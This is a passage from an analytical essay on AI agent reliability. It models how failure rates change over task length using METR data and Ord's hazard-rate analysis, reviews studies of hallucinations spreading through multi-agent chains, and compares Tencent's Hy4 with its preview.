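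If an agent fails at a constant rate, doubling the length of a task squares its chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task. At a constant rate, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time (its 80% horizon) should also be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

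Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing any one part can fail the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would predict about 6% success at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. As Ord noted, this could be because people recover better from their mistakes, but it could also be because the average combines stronger and weaker people.

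He no longer holds this view. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis of METR's data that allows the failure rate to change during a task. This analysis adds a number, *k*, to the model. If *r* is the length of a task divided by the agent's 50% horizon, then

chance of success = 0.5^(*r*^*k*)

A *k* of 1 means the failure rate is constant, and a *k* below 1 means it falls as the task goes on. Every AI model in the analysis had a *k* below 1, usually about 0.6, while people had a *k* of 0.37. The table shows what these values mean for agents and people with the same 50% horizon.

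| Task length, compared with the 50% horizon | Constant rate (*k* = 1) | Typical AI agent (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Half | 71% | 63% | 58% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Agents therefore do better on very long tasks than simple compounding predicts, and worse on short ones. One possible reason is that an agent that gets through the early part of a task has understood it and can repair later mistakes. Another is that agents fail hard tasks early, so the tasks still going after several hours are mostly easy ones, and the average failure rate falls even if each task's rate is constant. Ord raised this possibility in his first essay. METR's data don't show which explanation is right.

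METR fits a different curve, which matches the data slightly better than the new model does. The two are close around the 50% horizon but far apart at high reliability. According to Ord, the length of task that an agent can complete 99% of the time is 20 times shorter under the new model than under METR's curve. With a *k* of 0.6, that length is less than a thousandth of the 50% horizon under the new model, so an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about half a minute. An investment analyst needs reliability close to 99%, where the evidence is weakest.

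Task length predicts failure better on some benchmarks than on others. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for most models, doubling the task length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. On METR's original tasks the average was about 1.8, so an agent with a 50% success rate would drop to about 35% on tasks twice as long, the same as in the table. If the failure rate were constant throughout a task, it would drop to 25%.

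None of this work isolates hallucination. METR's agents also failed because they chose bad plans or couldn't write the code. If other mistakes ruin 5% of steps, the chance of completing ten steps without failure rises from 11% to 34% when the hallucination rate falls as in the Chinese figures. The gain is 23 percentage points, compared with 39 when hallucination is the only cause of failure.

### How false claims spread

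*Hallucination Cascade* (2026), a study of systems in which several agents pass text to one another, lists the main things that can happen to a false claim after an agent makes it. Later agents may preserve the claim, soften it, correct it, amplify it, or turn it into something else. If one agent invents a margin of 6.8% for Harrow & Pell, the next might copy it, write "around 7%", find the real figure of 5.9%, or conclude that the company is the most profitable in its industry. The compounding formula allows only for the worst of these outcomes.

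In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) also traced false claims through the work of six agents that search the web and write reports, including those of OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. They split each run into its smallest parts, such as single claims and planned actions. They then used an automatic checker to compare the claims with the pages the agent had found and to assess whether each action was based on an earlier hallucination.

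The researchers chose 100 tasks to provoke errors. Of these, 75 came from existing tests and had produced the most hallucinations in two other agents. The researchers made the other 25 unanswerable by changing a detail, such as a date.

Between 22% and 32% of the agents' claims were hallucinations, meaning that nothing the agent had retrieved supported them or that they cited the wrong page. But only 0.2% to 1.8% of the agents' actions built on earlier hallucinations. This second range covers five agents, since the paper gives no figure for Grok.

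Zhan and colleagues put more weight on the spread of errors. They name it as one of the main reasons research agents fail and call for designs that correct errors early. The two views are compatible, because a single misdirected search near the start can spoil a whole report while adding only one action to the count. The measure also doesn't count a false figure that an agent copies into its report without planning any action around it.

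Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that every hallucination ruins a run. The researchers had people check 20 complete runs, which contained about 8,800 parts, or an average of 440 per run. If each part had a 1% chance of ruining the run, only about one run in 80 would succeed.

The study also found that agents sometimes ignored a condition in the user's request, for example by listing part-time jobs when the user had asked for full-time ones. The usual kind of hallucination rate would miss such failures, because a report can be useless even when every sentence in it is true. The share of conditions that agents ignored ranged from 4% for OpenAI's agent to 28% for Salesforce's.

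Errors get harder to find as work moves through a chain of agents. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) tracked 346 false statements planted in a four-stage chain and tested at each stage whether the researchers' detection tools could still find them.

| What happened to the planted error | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable at all four stages | 244 | 70.5% |
| Undetectable from the second stage on | 37 | 10.7% |
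| Undetectable from the third stage on | 31 | 9.0% |
| Lost at the second stage, found at the third, lost again | 11 | 3.2% |
| Lost for a time, then detectable at the end | 12 | 3.5% |
| Missed at first, then detectable to the end | 6 | 1.7% |

The tools could detect at least 335 of the errors (97%) at the first stage, but at least 79 (23%) had become undetectable by the last. The tools could detect every error at one stage or more. The paper concludes that errors start out detectable and that the chain of agents makes them undetectable.

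This could happen in office work. An agent's first notes might give Harrow & Pell's margin as 6.8% with no source beside it, and a checker would notice the missing source at once. By the final slide, the number may have become "margins remained healthy", which gives a checker no figure to look up. The best time to check an agent's figures is therefore when it collects them, because a user who reads only the finished slides has fewer chances to catch a mistake.

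The results don't give a recovery rate. Detecting an error is easier than repairing it, and the study looked for errors with special tools that an ordinary agent may not use. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than a model's own. But the study does show that a model's recovery rate depends on when its work is checked.

### Hy4 and its preview on longer tasks

Besides the gain on Rabyte's investment research benchmark, Tencent reports that the final release of Hy4 improved on the preview by 19.1% on GameDev and 9.8% on GameLogic, two game development tests that also take many steps. Tencent gives neither the starting scores nor the number of steps, so these results can't show whether the final release's advantage grows with the length of the task.

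On Vals AI's test of tasks in a computer terminal, the preview scored 8.08% and final Hy4 scored 39.39%, which match eight and 39 successes out of 99 tasks. Under the simple model, we can use these scores to work out how much the failure rate per step fell without knowing the number of steps. The logarithms of the two success rates are −2.52 and −0.93, so the preview would have failed about 2.7 times as often at each step as the final release. The failure rate per step would therefore have fallen by about 63%, close to the 65% fall in the Chinese hallucination figures.

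This match is probably a coincidence. An agent in a terminal fails mostly because it types the wrong command or can't work out what to do. Tencent trained the final version specifically to operate a computer, and that training could explain the whole improvement, even if the model invented facts as often as before.

A time horizon for each version would be a better comparison, because it would show how success changes with task length. However, METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR may not measure every release.

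Anyone able to run both versions could test the argument about agents more directly by giving them the same research tasks in short and long forms, with the same search tool, and checking every figure in the results. If the simple model were right and Tencent's Chinese figures were rates per step, the preview would complete 18% of the ten-step tasks and the final release 57%, and about 25 tasks for each version would probably be enough to show the difference. If repairs narrowed the gap to 53% and 58%, the test would need about 1,500 tasks for each version.
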